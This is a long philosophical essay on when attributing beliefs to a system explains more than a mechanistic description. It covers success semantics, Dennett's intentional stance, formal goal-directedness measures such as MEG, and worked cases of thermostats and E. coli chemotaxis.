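# When attributing beliefs explains more than describing the mechanism, from thermostats and animals to neural networks

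## What the test says and what it is meant to decide

To attribute a belief to something is to claim that it takes the world to be a certain way, usually to explain or predict what it does. People attribute beliefs to each other, to dogs, to chess programs and sometimes to central heating systems, and philosophers disagree about which of these attributions make sense. The indispensability test is one proposed way to decide. It allows attributing a belief only where doing so predicts or unifies behaviour better than describing the mechanism does.

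A woman walks from her desk to the fridge because she wants milk and believes there is some there. Philosophers call an explanation that cites what someone believes and wants an intentional explanation, though "intentional" here has little to do with doing things on purpose. A mechanistic description of the same walk would trace signals through her nerves and muscles without mentioning what she believes is in the fridge. A belief's content is what the belief is about, which determines what would make it true or false. The content of her belief is that there is milk in the fridge.

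Success semantics is one account of what makes a state of her brain a state about milk. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched it in 1927 with the example of a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that any set of actions with such a condition of usefulness might count as a belief that the condition holds. Jamie Whyte developed this into a general theory in 1990. According to his formula, quoted by Nanay (2012) in *Success semantics*, a belief's truth condition is whatever would guarantee that the belief, combined with any desire, causes an action that fulfils the desire.

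The words "any desire" matter. The woman's belief and her desire for milk lead her to go to the fridge, which gets her milk if there is milk in it. If she is out shopping and wants only to avoid buying milk she doesn't need, the same belief leads her to walk past the dairy shelf, which satisfies that desire if there is milk in the fridge. The condition stays the same when the desire changes, so that condition is the content of the belief.

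On this view, a belief's causes do not settle what it is about. In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau gives the example of someone who wants ice-cream and heads for the fridge. Her action shows that she believes there is ice-cream in it, even if she is forgetful and the belief is left over from what the fridge used to hold. Much of the theory's appeal is that it allows for such mistakes. People are often wrong in predictable ways, and a theory on which beliefs are about whatever regularly causes them has trouble allowing for this.

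### How a thermostat comes to have beliefs

Whyte's formula doesn't mention a brain, so it can be applied to an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch that turns on the furnace. The dial setting takes the place of the desire, the bend of the strip takes the place of the belief, and the closing of the switch takes the place of the action. Closing the switch brings the room to the temperature on the dial if the room is colder than that, so the bent strip has a truth condition, namely that the room is too cold. It can even be false, if a cold bottle resting against the casing bends the strip when the room is already warm enough. *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, an essay by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, also uses a thermostat to illustrate how belief, desire and behaviour fit together. The thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks"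 that closing the switch will do it, and closes the switch (the quotation marks are Bennett's).

Some marine bacteria pass the test in the same way. They contain magnetosomes, tiny magnetic bodies that line them up with the Earth's field. Oxygen is lethal to them, and they swim along the field towards the oxygen-free water near the bottom. Swimming that way benefits them if oxygen-free water lies in that direction, so by the formula their alignment is a belief that it does. Souza Filho, in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, lists other cases that pass, including the antidiuretic hormone. The brain releases this hormone when the blood becomes too concentrated, and it makes the kidneys correct the balance, so a person's kidneys would act on beliefs about her blood.

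This is called the liberality problem, because the theory counts too many things as believers. Souza Filho states the problem for representations in general, meaning any states that are about something. Belief is the most familiar kind. A philosopher could therefore accept that the metal strip represents the cold and still deny that it believes anything.

A defender of success semantics can also object to the substitutions, since a dial setting is not obviously a desire. In 1991 Whyte tied the simplest desires to reinforcement. Roughly, a state is a desire for cherries if getting cherries makes the state go away and makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever got them. A thermostat's results don't make it more likely to repeat anything, so on Whyte's full theory it seems to have no desires, and therefore no beliefs. A heating controller that learned from its results would probably still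 qualify as having both.

Papineau has a different account of desires, in which a desire's object is the effect that natural selection designed it to produce. Bacteria have many states with such effects, but he doubts that talk of representation fits them as it fits people, because a simple organism's state has a series of useful effects. When a frog snaps at a fly, it catches the fly, fills its stomach, gets nutrients into its blood and eventually produces more frogs, and nothing in the frog singles out one of these effects as the goal. A person who wants ice-cream, by contrast, wants the ice-cream itself, whatever eating it later does for her descendants. Papineau concludes that simple biological states have content only relative to the larger system in which one chooses to place them.

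### What the standard objections do to the list of believers

The replies to two objections to success semantics change which systems count as having beliefs, though the objections themselves have little to do with thermostats. The first objection is that an action depends on many beliefs at once. The woman gets her milk only if she is also right about where the kitchen is, so a true belief about the milk does not guarantee success by itself. Nanay describes the usual reply, which treats beliefs like the unknowns in a set of simultaneous equations. The belief about the milk helps to produce many different actions, combined with different beliefs each time, and its content is what it contributes to the success of all of them.

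The reply works only for a system that does many things with one state. González de Prado Salas (2018) argues in *Still Unsuccessful* that young children and animals probably don't do enough. The thermostat is the extreme case, since its strip does exactly one thing. Closing the switch warms the room if the room is cold, the furnace has fuel and the wire is sound, and the thermostat has no other action whose success depends on the cold but not the fuel. The reply that saves the theory for adults is therefore a reason to deny the thermostat any definite belief about temperature. Unfortunately, it is also some reason to deny definite beliefs to a toddler.

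Ignorance can make an action fail just as false belief can. Even if all the woman's beliefs are true, she won't get milk if somebody has locked the fridge. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way. Nanay objects that if this extra belief is simply what she needs in order to act, it need only be the thought that she has a chance, and the truth of that thought doesn't guarantee success. If it is instead defined as the belief whose truth would guarantee success, the formula is true by definition and therefore empty. González de Prado Salas finds the charge of emptiness too quick, but thinks that there are endless possible obstacles and that some may threaten every action a given belief leads to. In that case, even an adult's behaviour might not isolate what she believes. Either way, the extra belief makes the formula harder to apply to the bacterium, which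 would now need a belief about obstacles in general.

Nanay's own repair drops beliefs and covers only what he calls pragmatic representations, the states immediately behind an action, such as the one that sets the reach and the grip when someone picks up an apple. A correct pragmatic representation makes success more likely, whatever the agent's other mental states, but does not guarantee it. Nanay argues that these states are not beliefs, citing a demonstration with goggles that shift everything to the left. People learn to throw a ball into a basket while wearing the goggles, then take them off, miss, and have to learn again, although their beliefs about where the basket is have not changed. On Nanay's view, any animal that can chase prey or run from a predator must have pragmatic representations, but he leaves open which of these animals also have beliefs.

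It isn't clear that the repair gives even the representations a definite content. González de Prado Salas gives the example of a frog in the northern hemisphere that aims its tongue at a particular spot. The frog is more likely to succeed if the fly is somewhere in the northern hemisphere than if it isn't. Because tongues stray, the frog is also more likely to succeed if the fly is slightly to the right of the spot than if it is somewhere else in the universe. Both conditions raise the chance of success, but neither is what the frog represents.

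### The test and its parts

None of this separates the woman from the bacterium in a way most people would accept, so a more direct reply to the liberality problem has some appeal. One such reply is the indispensability test, under which we ascribe a belief to a system only where an intentional explanation of its behaviour predicts or unifies better than a mechanistic description does. The name is a little too strong, since the intentional explanation only has to be better, not the only one that works. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, supplies the underlying idea that attributing thoughts to animals would have no justification if it did not explain behaviour. Morgan's canon is an older, related rule from 1894 against explaining an action by a higher psychological faculty when a lower one would do.

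Souza Filho's "explanatory role criterion" is close to the test, but it concerns representation rather than belief. It allows a scientist to call a state a representation only if doing so explains something that the account without representations cannot. The philosopher Tyler Burge had already applied this standard to the magnetic bacteria. He argued that the function of the magnetosomes, the normal environment and the sensitivity to magnetic force explain everything the bacteria do, so the word "representation" adds nothing.

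Prediction is the simplest part of the test. Someone who knows what the woman wants and believes can predict that she will go through the dining room if a ladder blocks the hall, without knowing anything about her nerves. Unification means covering different behaviours with one explanation. A single belief explains why she goes to the fridge, walks past the dairy shelf and tells her son to help himself, even though these actions share almost no muscle movements.

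Whether attributing a belief explains more depends on the alternative it is compared with. Souza Filho distinguishes three ways to explain a simple organism that moves away from a stimulus: the causal chain alone, the chain plus a goal, and the chain plus a goal and a representation. Adding the goal explains why some movements count as successes and others as failures, but in so simple a case, adding the representation explains nothing more. For example, attributing to a bacterium a belief about oxygen-free water explains more than a list of causes from magnetic pull to movement, but no more than an account that also includes what the movement is for. If the comparison leaves out the goal-based account, the bacterium passes the test.

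Souza Filho thinks that attributing a representation does explain more when an animal has a constancy mechanism, which keeps a sensory state the same while the stimulation varies. A grey cup looks evenly grey to a person even when half of it is in shadow, and vervet monkeys give their eagle alarm call for an eagle at many distances and angles. Souza Filho argues that a mechanistic account gives a separate causal chain for each pattern of light, whereas "it represents an eagle" covers them all and predicts what the monkey will do in new lighting. On these grounds, monkeys and honeybees pass the test, and paramecia and the magnetic bacteria fail it.

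The comparison seems unfair to the mechanist, who can do more than list causal chains. She can describe the constancy mechanism itself, a single device that turns many inputs into one state, and so give a unified explanation without using the word "representation". Whether the monkey passes the test depends on whether that description counts as one of the rival explanations.

The test can also deny beliefs to things that have them. If having a belief consists in some arrangement of natural facts, as it does according to success semantics, then a description of those facts will always explain as much as talk of belief does. Souza Filho makes this objection to Burge. A critic can take any theory that reduces representation to something else and restate it without mentioning representation, but this does not show that there was no representation. If every such restatement counted against belief,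 the test would deny beliefs to the woman as well as the bacterium. This is close to the argument that complete knowledge of a mechanism makes belief redundant. A supporter of the test therefore has to say which mechanistic descriptions may compete with attributions of belief, and why.

### Three readings of a pass

On the evidential reading, if a system passes the test, the usefulness of the intentional explanation is evidence that the system has beliefs. Whether it has them does not depend on anyone's explanation. Daniel Dennett partly takes this view in *True Believers*, where he argues that belief is an objective phenomenon but that only the success of a predictive strategy can confirm that it exists. He calls this strategy the "intentional stance", which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

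On the pragmatic reading, passing the test justifies describing a system in terms of beliefs but doesn't establish what is inside it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) takes this view of thermostats, arguing that even if sceptics are right that a thermostat lacks something essential to being an agent, a theory of the sense in which it behaves as though it were one is worth having. Gigasquid's *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a blog series on the computer scientist John McCarthy, gives an example. If the house is cold, one can ask whether the thermostat has a false belief about the temperature or a true one that it failed to act on. The answer distinguishes a faulty sensor from a failure later in the system, and the person repairing the heating can ask the question without deciding whether thermostats have minds.

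The boldest reading is the constitutive one, on which to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour intentional explanation captures better, and there is no further fact for a sceptic to deny. The philosopher Stich comes close to this in setting out Dennett's position, when he describes an intentional system as any object toward which one can successfully adopt the intentional stance. Papineau names Dennett among those who think everyday psychology describes how people interact with their surroundings and implies nothing about the machinery inside. Dennett's sentence in *True Believers* fits either reading, which is one reason to distinguish them.

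The constitutive reading has its own difficulty, because which explanation is better can depend on who is asking. González de Prado Salas points out that one person may explain a bird's catching an insect by the state of the air and another by the insect's path, and both explanations can be good. If belief consists in explanatory advantage, and that advantage depends on the explainer's interests, then the bird's beliefs depend on them too. Souza Filho, borrowing from Dennett, replies that a pattern of successful behaviour exists whether or not anyone notices it. This explains how a bird can have beliefs when nobody is watching it, but it helps less with the dependence on interests, because the pattern does not include a comparison between explanations of it.

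How much the test can settle about the thermostat depends on which reading we choose. Success semantics is a theory of what it is to have a belief, so only the constitutive reading directly contradicts it. On the pragmatic reading, a defender of the theory can agree that a thermostat's beliefs are rarely worth mentioning and still maintain that it has them. On the evidential reading, the test gives someone who already doubts the theory a reason not to attribute beliefs to the thermostat, but she would have to reconsider if it began to do things we could predict only by attributing beliefs to it.

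## The thermostat and the choice of rival description

Whichever reading of the test we choose, someone has to write two descriptions of the thermostat and compare them. Dennett distinguishes three stances, the physical, the design and the intentional, and each yields its own description. From the physical stance, we find out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics. For the old-fashioned thermostat, we need to know that the strip combines two metals that shrink by different amounts as they cool, how far it bends for each degree, and how wide the gap to the contact is. This is laborious, but it works whatever happens to the device, even if somebody packs it in dry ice.

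From the design stance, we ignore what the thermostat is made of and assume that it works as its makers intended. We then predict that it will light the furnace when the room is colder than the dial setting. We can do this without opening the casing, and the prediction is the same whether the thermostat uses a metal strip or an electronic sensor. The prediction fails when the device is faulty, and then we have to go back to the physics.

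From the intentional stance, we work out what a thing ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The thermostat is in a room at 17 degrees, so it ought to believe that the room is at 17 degrees. Its purpose is to hold the room at 20, so it ought to want the room to be at 20. We therefore predict that it will light the furnace, which we had already predicted in one step from the design stance.

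### An answer to the liberality problem

This recipe works on anything, as Dennett shows with the lectern in his lecture room. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will not move, and it doesn't. Dennett objects that we already knew this and chose the beliefs to fit, so the intentional stance gave us no new predictive power.

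The complaint applies more mildly to the thermostat, which at least does something. Dennett remarks that people with little mechanical aptitude may find it handy to talk about a thermostat's beliefs, but that engineers can fully understand the device without doing so. This suggests an answer to the liberality problem. A simple thermostat fails the test because attributing beliefs to it adds nothing to a design description, which already predicts everything it does.

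In *True Believers*, however, Dennett doesn't use the point to exclude thermostats. He thinks it would be intolerable if a thing were a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one, and he argues that even all-knowing Martians would miss something real if they saw no beliefs in people. He defines a believer as any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously", without mentioning rival descriptions. By that definition a thermostat is a believer of the most degenerate kind, and Dennett says there is "no magic moment" in the transition from it to a system that really represents the world.

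Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, thinks that Dennett should have made the comparison part of the definition. Bennett asks why anyone should explain an animal's movements by its thoughts when a chemical explanation goes deeper. He answers that the intentional explanation unifies the movements, since only the idea of getting food covers all the ways in which the animal looks for it. One could also answer that we often don't know the chemistry, or that the choice of stance needs no justification, but Bennett would allow intentional explanation only where it unifies in this way, which he calls the unity condition. The condition fails for an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, because one kind of stimulus and one kind of movement cover all the facts.

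Like the animal with the tentacles, the thermostat has one kind of input and one kind of output, linked by a single rule. Bennett accepts that this makes the legitimacy of intentional explanation a matter of degree, but he notes that some things can be too low on the scale to qualify at all. He also quotes a later remark of Dennett's that comes close to Bennett's own criterion, that confirming "a much too simple mechanical explanation" counts against the intentional one.

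### Making the thermostat more complicated

Dennett is mainly interested in what happens as the thermostat becomes less simple. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, then removes most of their content. The thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most it believes that some A is too F and that it should therefore do K. An engineer could connect the same mechanism to a float and a valve to regulate the water in a tank, or connect it differently to regulate the speed of a train, so its state is about this boiler only because somebody connected it to this boiler.

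Dennett then adds parts to the thermostat. An eye that recognises shivering people gives it a second way to find out that the room is cold, and also makes it hard to use on a water tank. An ear lets it learn the temperature from what people say. Some knowledge of geography lets it conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. It also gets more tasks, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping. Each addition rules out some of the other situations in which the same machinery would have worked. Eventually only one situation is left in practice, though never in principle, and Dennett then says that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

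Separately, the additions make the rival descriptions worse. A device with ten yes-or-no signals can receive 1,024 combinations, so a list of what it does in each case would have 1,024 lines. "It thinks the room is cold and wants it warm" might cover hundreds of them. The two effects usually go together, but they don't have to. For example, the intentional stance is very useful for a chess program that receives and returns strings of characters, because the program is hard to predict without saying that it wants to win. But the program would work just as well if the strings stood for moves in a war game with the same structure, so its states could be about either game.

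An engineer can avoid the list, as the mechanist could with the monkey's constancy mechanism, by describing one component that combines the signals into a temperature estimate and another that acts on that estimate. The enriched thermostat therefore passes the test easily when the rival is a list, but it is doubtful whether it passes when the rival is a good design description.

### A score against chance

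Several researchers have made comparisons of this kind mathematical. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) define a quantity called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start from a policy, meaning whatever determines a system's actions from its observations, and a possible goal, written as a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome. For every average utility that some policy could achieve, they take the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the system beyond the average utility it achieves. Together, these policies predict how something with that goal might behave, from perfect pursuit through pure chance to perfect avoidance.

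The score is the accuracy of the best prediction in the family, minus the accuracy of a blind guess:

MEG = the maximum, over policies p in the family, of the average of Σ [ln p(action | observation) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of actions available, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and the average runs over what the system actually does. The logarithm of a probability is 0 when the prediction is certain and correct, and becomes more negative as the prediction gets worse.

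Suppose a thermostat can either light the furnace or leave it off, and the utility is +1 when it does what its reading requires and −1 when it doesn't. The family then gives the required action the probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), where β measures how reliably the thermostat pursues the goal. If the thermostat always takes the required action, the best prediction has β at infinity and gives each action it takes probability 1. Its score is ln 1 − ln ½, or 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions. If it acts at random, the best prediction has β at 0 and gives each action probability ½, so the score is ln ½ − ln ½, or 0. A thermostat that takes the required action 80% of the time scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues give the same figures for a mouse that chooses between left and right to find cheese.

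MacDermott and colleagues say they subtract the accuracy of the uniform distribution to make chance the baseline in this formula. The definition includes no mechanistic description of the system, so the simple thermostat gets the maximum score. Yet the rule "light the furnace if the reading is below the setting" also gives each of the thermostat's actions probability 1. With that rule as the baseline, the score would be ln 1 − ln 1, or 0, a tie between the rule and the attribution of beliefs.

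A high MEG therefore doesn't show that a system passes the indispensability test. MEG is closer to Dennett's official definition, which also leaves out the rival description. Like Dennett, it separates the lectern from the thermostat, because the lectern can do only one thing, so a blind guess predicts it perfectly and its score can't rise above 0. Summing over decisions also fits Dennett's word "voluminously", though perhaps too closely. A thermostat that makes one correct decision a minute scores almost 1,000 points in a day, while a perfect chess player with thirty legal moves on each of forty turns can score at most about 136.

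Other changes to the thermostat show what affects the score. A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats warm rooms and lets cold ones get colder, still scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its behavior just as well. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a minus sign.) Cutting the wire to the furnace drops the score for room temperature to 0, since nothing the thermostat does can affect the room. If the switch is stuck on, the score depends on the weather. It is 0 if the room is too cold half the time, but 0.19 if the room is too cold 80% of the time, the same as for a working thermostat that makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that the score reflects only the circumstances in which they observe the system.

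They also computed the score in a small grid world in which an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, an optimal agent's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9. The score measures how much a system's behaviour supports the claim that it has a certain goal rather than none. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

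### A score against other devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) do include a mechanistic rival. They treat a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which chooses outputs to achieve a goal. They say they leave out the design stance, but their device rule for a thermostat, to start heating when the temperature is too low, is what Dennett would call a design description. They describe the thermostat as on a knife edge, because the device rule and the goal of keeping the room near the set temperature are about equally simple. A falling stone is an easier case, because Newton's laws give its path directly, while saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

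To make this precise, they use Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis into the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence. They average the probability of the observed behaviour over all the devices they allow to get M_d, and over all the agents they allow to get M_g. If an agent and a device are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is M_g/(M_g + M_d).

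One test of this method used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in front of it, while an agent headed for one of the balloons with occasional wrong steps. When the triangle went round in circles, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. When it went straight to a balloon, they were more than 900 to one that it was an agent. A triangle that moved at random was given a 0.92 probability of being a device, although guessing blindly among four moves would have predicted its 100 steps slightly better than either hypothesis. The method assumes that everything is either a device or an agent, so it can favour one description even when both fit poorly.

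Which hypothesis fits better depends heavily on the classes of agents and devices considered. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypothesis fitted this path better when Orseau and colleagues allowed only agents with a fixed goal, but the agent hypothesis fitted it much better when they allowed agents that sometimes change goals.

They did not run the thermostat through their method, but the same kind of calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the thermostat has had equal numbers of cold and warm readings and has always responded correctly. The devices might have one unknown probability of lighting the furnace when the reading is cold and another when it is warm, or they might follow one of four fixed rules (always light it, never light it, light it when cold, light it when warm). The agents might have the single goal of holding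 the set temperature and make errors at an unknown rate, or they might pursue one of four goals without error (hold the set temperature, get away from it, get as hot as possible, get as cold as possible). These choices give the following probabilities that the thermostat is an agent.

| Devices | Agents | After 20 readings | After 200 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown tendency for each reading | One goal, unknown error rate | 85% | 98% |
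| Four fixed rules | One goal, unknown error rate | 16% | 2% |
| Four fixed rules | Four goals, no errors | 50% | 50% |

More observations favour "agent" in one comparison and "device" in another, and leave the last exactly balanced. The agent description does better in the top row because the thermostat's goal links its behaviour in the cold to its behaviour in the warmth, whereas the flexible device description has to be fitted to each separately. This advantage is called unification in the test. A device description with a fixed rule links the two just as well, so the agent description loses its advantage.

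Orseau and colleagues consider including every device that a computer could simulate, with less weight for those that take longer programs to describe. This Solomonoff prior avoids hand-picking the devices. However, one of those programs is an interpreter that takes any goal and works out the best actions for it. Any agent can then be redescribed as a device by adding the interpreter's fixed length to its description, so the evidence for agency can never exceed that length, however long we watch. They also consider a "speed prior", which penalises slow programs. Their method doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest penalising complicated goals twice as heavily to compensate. That may be sensible, but it means adjusting the rival description until the answers look right.

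Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, make the choice of rival explicit. They consider different methods of generating a policy, such as picking one at random, or picking a random reward function and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They define a policy's goal-directedness as the ratio of its probability under the more goal-directed method to its probability under the less goal-directed one, so the score depends on which two methods are compared.

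### Is the score in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system. They support this with several problem cases, some more troubling than others.

In one case, a mouse wanders around a maze that contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering looks the same as searching. MEG gives this mouse 0, and Rajcic and Søgaard point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get there. This isn't a defect if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because we can't tell whether a mouse likes cheese by watching it in a maze without any.

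Their question about how finely to specify a goal is harder. The mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The thermostat might aim at a warm room, comfortable occupants or a straight metal strip. MacDermott and colleagues add to the difficulty by proving that if an intermediate variable accounts for the whole connection between a system's decisions and an outcome, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. If the occupants' comfort depends only on the room's temperature, the thermostat scores at least as high for temperature as for comfort. The system's own actions come first in the chain, and MacDermott and colleagues note that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards those. The frog's snap at a fly raised the same difficulty about which of a series of effects is the goal. The score can't identify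 the goal, because the observer has already chosen which effect to measure.

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they argue that networks do not directly encode their goals. But the weights determine what a network does, so one could presumably identify its task by running it on examples of both. The experiment shows that one way of reading goals from weights failed, but it doesn't show that the weights contain no information about a network's goal.

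Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a thermostat's score depends not only on the thermostat but also on the chosen variables, the baseline and the circumstances of observation. That doesn't make the score a matter of opinion. The height of a hill depends on whether we measure from sea level or from the valley floor, but once we have chosen, there is a correct answer. Dennett similarly says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about how well it works are objective. Rajcic and Søgaard are still willing to treat the measures as useful tools if researchers state their assumptions openly and use the measures only in suitable settings.

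The criticism is most damaging to the constitutive reading of the test, on which having beliefs consists in passing it. If the thermostat passes against one rival description and fails against another, defenders of this reading have to say which rival counts. The natural choice is the best mechanistic description anyone could give, which for the simple thermostat is its own rule. Attributing a belief only ties with that rule, and the test requires it to do better, so the thermostat fails. The best description is harder to identify for more complicated systems, because a short description may be slow to use and a fast one may be long.

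### From goals to beliefs

All of these measures concern goals, and none of the scores above is evidence about belief. MEG predicts what a system would do if it pursued a goal with accurate expectations about the results of its actions. A mouse might want cheese more than anything but be convinced that the cheese is always on the left. If the cheese is on the left half the time, a mouse that always goes left scores 0, the same as one that moves at random. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to have an imperfect model of its surroundings and to revise it as it learns, but the observer supplies the model and infers only the goal. The calculation for the balloons also assumes that the agent knows the layout of the grid.

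To attribute beliefs, an observer has to infer both the system's goal and how it takes the world to be. Many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. The mouse may believe that the cheese is on the left, or it may just like going left. The thermostat is a harder case. If its sensor reads two degrees too high, it will light the furnace only when the room is two degrees colder than the dial setting. It will do the same if the sensor is accurate but the thermostat "wants" the room two degrees cooler than the dial says. The switch responds only to the difference between the reading and the setting, so an observer cannot tell a false belief from an unusual desire by anything the thermostat does.

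Looking inside a system gives only limited help in deciding whether to attribute beliefs to it. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* describes an earlier proposal, called a consistent Bayesian interpretation, which considers a system's internal states as well as its outward behaviour. It interprets the states as beliefs that change as Bayes' rule requires when new information arrives, and the conditions for doing so are relatively weak. For example, we could interpret a thermostat's bent strip as certainty that the room is too cold and a straight one as certainty that it isn't, and imagine a world in which the strip is never wrong. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are in general many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

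If such an interpretation were enough for belief, the liberality problem would return. The test also requires the interpretation to predict or unify something that the rule linking the reading to the switch does not. That becomes possible when a device uses one state for several purposes. Suppose Dennett's enriched thermostat also drains the water pipes when there is a danger of frost, and one mild day it burns extra fuel and drains the pipes. A desire for a warmer room would explain only the extra fuel use, but a false belief that the house is freezing would explain both.

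## The bacterium that follows sugar and the ant that walks home

Dennett's enriched thermostat is imaginary, so a philosopher can give it whatever mechanism suits the argument. Biologists have already described the mechanisms of some living things in great detail. *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium, swims towards sugars and other nutrients by a chemical mechanism that researchers have studied for half a century. The desert ant *Cataglyphis* wanders over the Saharan flats until it finds food, then walks straight back to a nest it cannot see. Few people would credit the bacterium with beliefs, but many would be unsure about the ant. At least six philosophers have proposed a lower boundary for belief, or for representation in general, and these two organisms are good cases for testing where each boundary falls.

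### Runs, tumbles and ten seconds of memory

*E. coli* cannot steer. Its motors rotate long filaments, and when they turn counterclockwise, the cell swims forward in a fairly straight "run" that lasts about a second. When they turn clockwise, the cell "tumbles" and ends up pointing in a random direction. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* credits Howard Berg and others with showing that the cell responds to changes in sugar concentration over time as it swims. It doesn't compare the sugar at its front with the sugar at its back.

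*Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes the mechanism. Receptors in the cell's membrane control an enzyme called CheA, which attaches phosphate groups to itself and passes them to a small protein called CheY. When CheY carries a phosphate, it binds to the motor and makes it turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles more when CheA is active. Sugar that binds to the receptors suppresses CheA, and the cell keeps running.

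Without adaptation, the cell would swim straight on wherever sugar was plentiful, even if it was heading towards less of it. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. CheB needs phosphate from CheA to work well, so when sugar suppresses CheA, methyl groups build up until CheA recovers. This takes about ten seconds, whereas CheA reacts to the sugar in a fraction of a second, so the number of methyl groups reflects the concentration a few seconds ago. *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network* describes this delay as a short-term memory.

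If somebody stirs sugar evenly into the dish, the cells tumble less for a few seconds and then go back to normal, even though the added sugar is still there. A short rule covers this: tumble less than usual when the concentration has recently risen, and more when it has fallen. Runs towards the sugar then last longer than runs away from it, so the cell drifts towards the sugar.

### What a belief would add to the bacterium

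We can predict a longer run by saying that a running cell wants sugar and believes there is more of it ahead. The rule predicts this too, and it also predicts the return to normal in the stirred dish. Attributing a belief is misleading in one respect, because an animal that believed the sugar was behind it would turn round, while a bacterium only tumbles, and its next direction may be just as bad.

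There is a much better case for the belief than this. Nakamura and Kobayashi (2020), in *A connection between bacterial chemotactic network and optimal filtering*, asked how an ideal reasoner would judge the cell's direction from a noisy record of concentrations. They simplified the cell's world to a line along which it swims either up or down the gradient, with an occasional random change of direction. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the cell is heading down, in a form that closely resembles the standard model of the chemistry:

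receptor activity = 1/(1 + e^f), where f = N(log L − αm)

probability of heading down = 1/(1 + e^θ), where θ = K log L − κμ

Here L is the sugar concentration, m is the methylation level, and N, α, K and κ are constants. Methylation corresponds to the ideal reasoner's μ, which corrects for the chance that the cell has changed direction since the last reading. Receptor activity corresponds to the probability of heading the wrong way. They take N to be 6, and their fit puts a fully adapted cell at an activity of 0.28. By the formula, a sudden 10% rise in sugar lowers the activity to 0.18, so one could say that the cell's confidence that it is heading the right way rises from 72% to 82%.

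This adds to the chemical account. Biologists had measured how quickly methylation changes at each level of receptor activity, but they could not derive the curve from what they knew of the enzymes. The ideal reasoner's μ has to change along a definite curve, which is gentle around half activity and drops sharply near full activity. After Nakamura and Kobayashi adjusted two constants, this curve matched the measured one well. *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis* (Nakamura and Kobayashi, 2021) also derives the best way to use the signal, given a utility for moving up the gradient and a penalty for departing from a constant tumbling rate. The best strategy is to estimate the cell's direction and set the tumbling rate from that estimate, using nothing else from the cell's past. The estimate and the function that turns it into a tumbling rate look a good deal like a belief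 and a rule for acting on it.

The match is imperfect, because the fit implies that the cell expects to change direction about 0.03 times a second, whereas measurements of tumbling put the best value between about 0.3 and 1. Nakamura and Kobayashi suggest that laboratory conditions may be misleading, that N may be larger than 6, or that evolution has optimised the network's structure but not its constants. A larger N doesn't close the gap, since even 20, the top of the range they mention, gives only about 0.11. The resemblance may also seem more impressive than it is, since *Formalising the intentional stance 1* found that a Bayesian reading of a system's states requires relatively little.

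Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, recorded CheA's activity in single cells and calculated how much information it carries about whether the concentration is rising. In a shallow gradient, it carries about a hundredth of a bit per second. To be sure which way it was going, a cell would need one bit per run, or about one bit per second. A hundredth of a bit would raise an undecided cell's confidence from 50% to roughly 56%, so "it believes there is more sugar ahead" is a considerable overstatement. The cells still use this information well, climbing at about 66% of the highest speed it allows.

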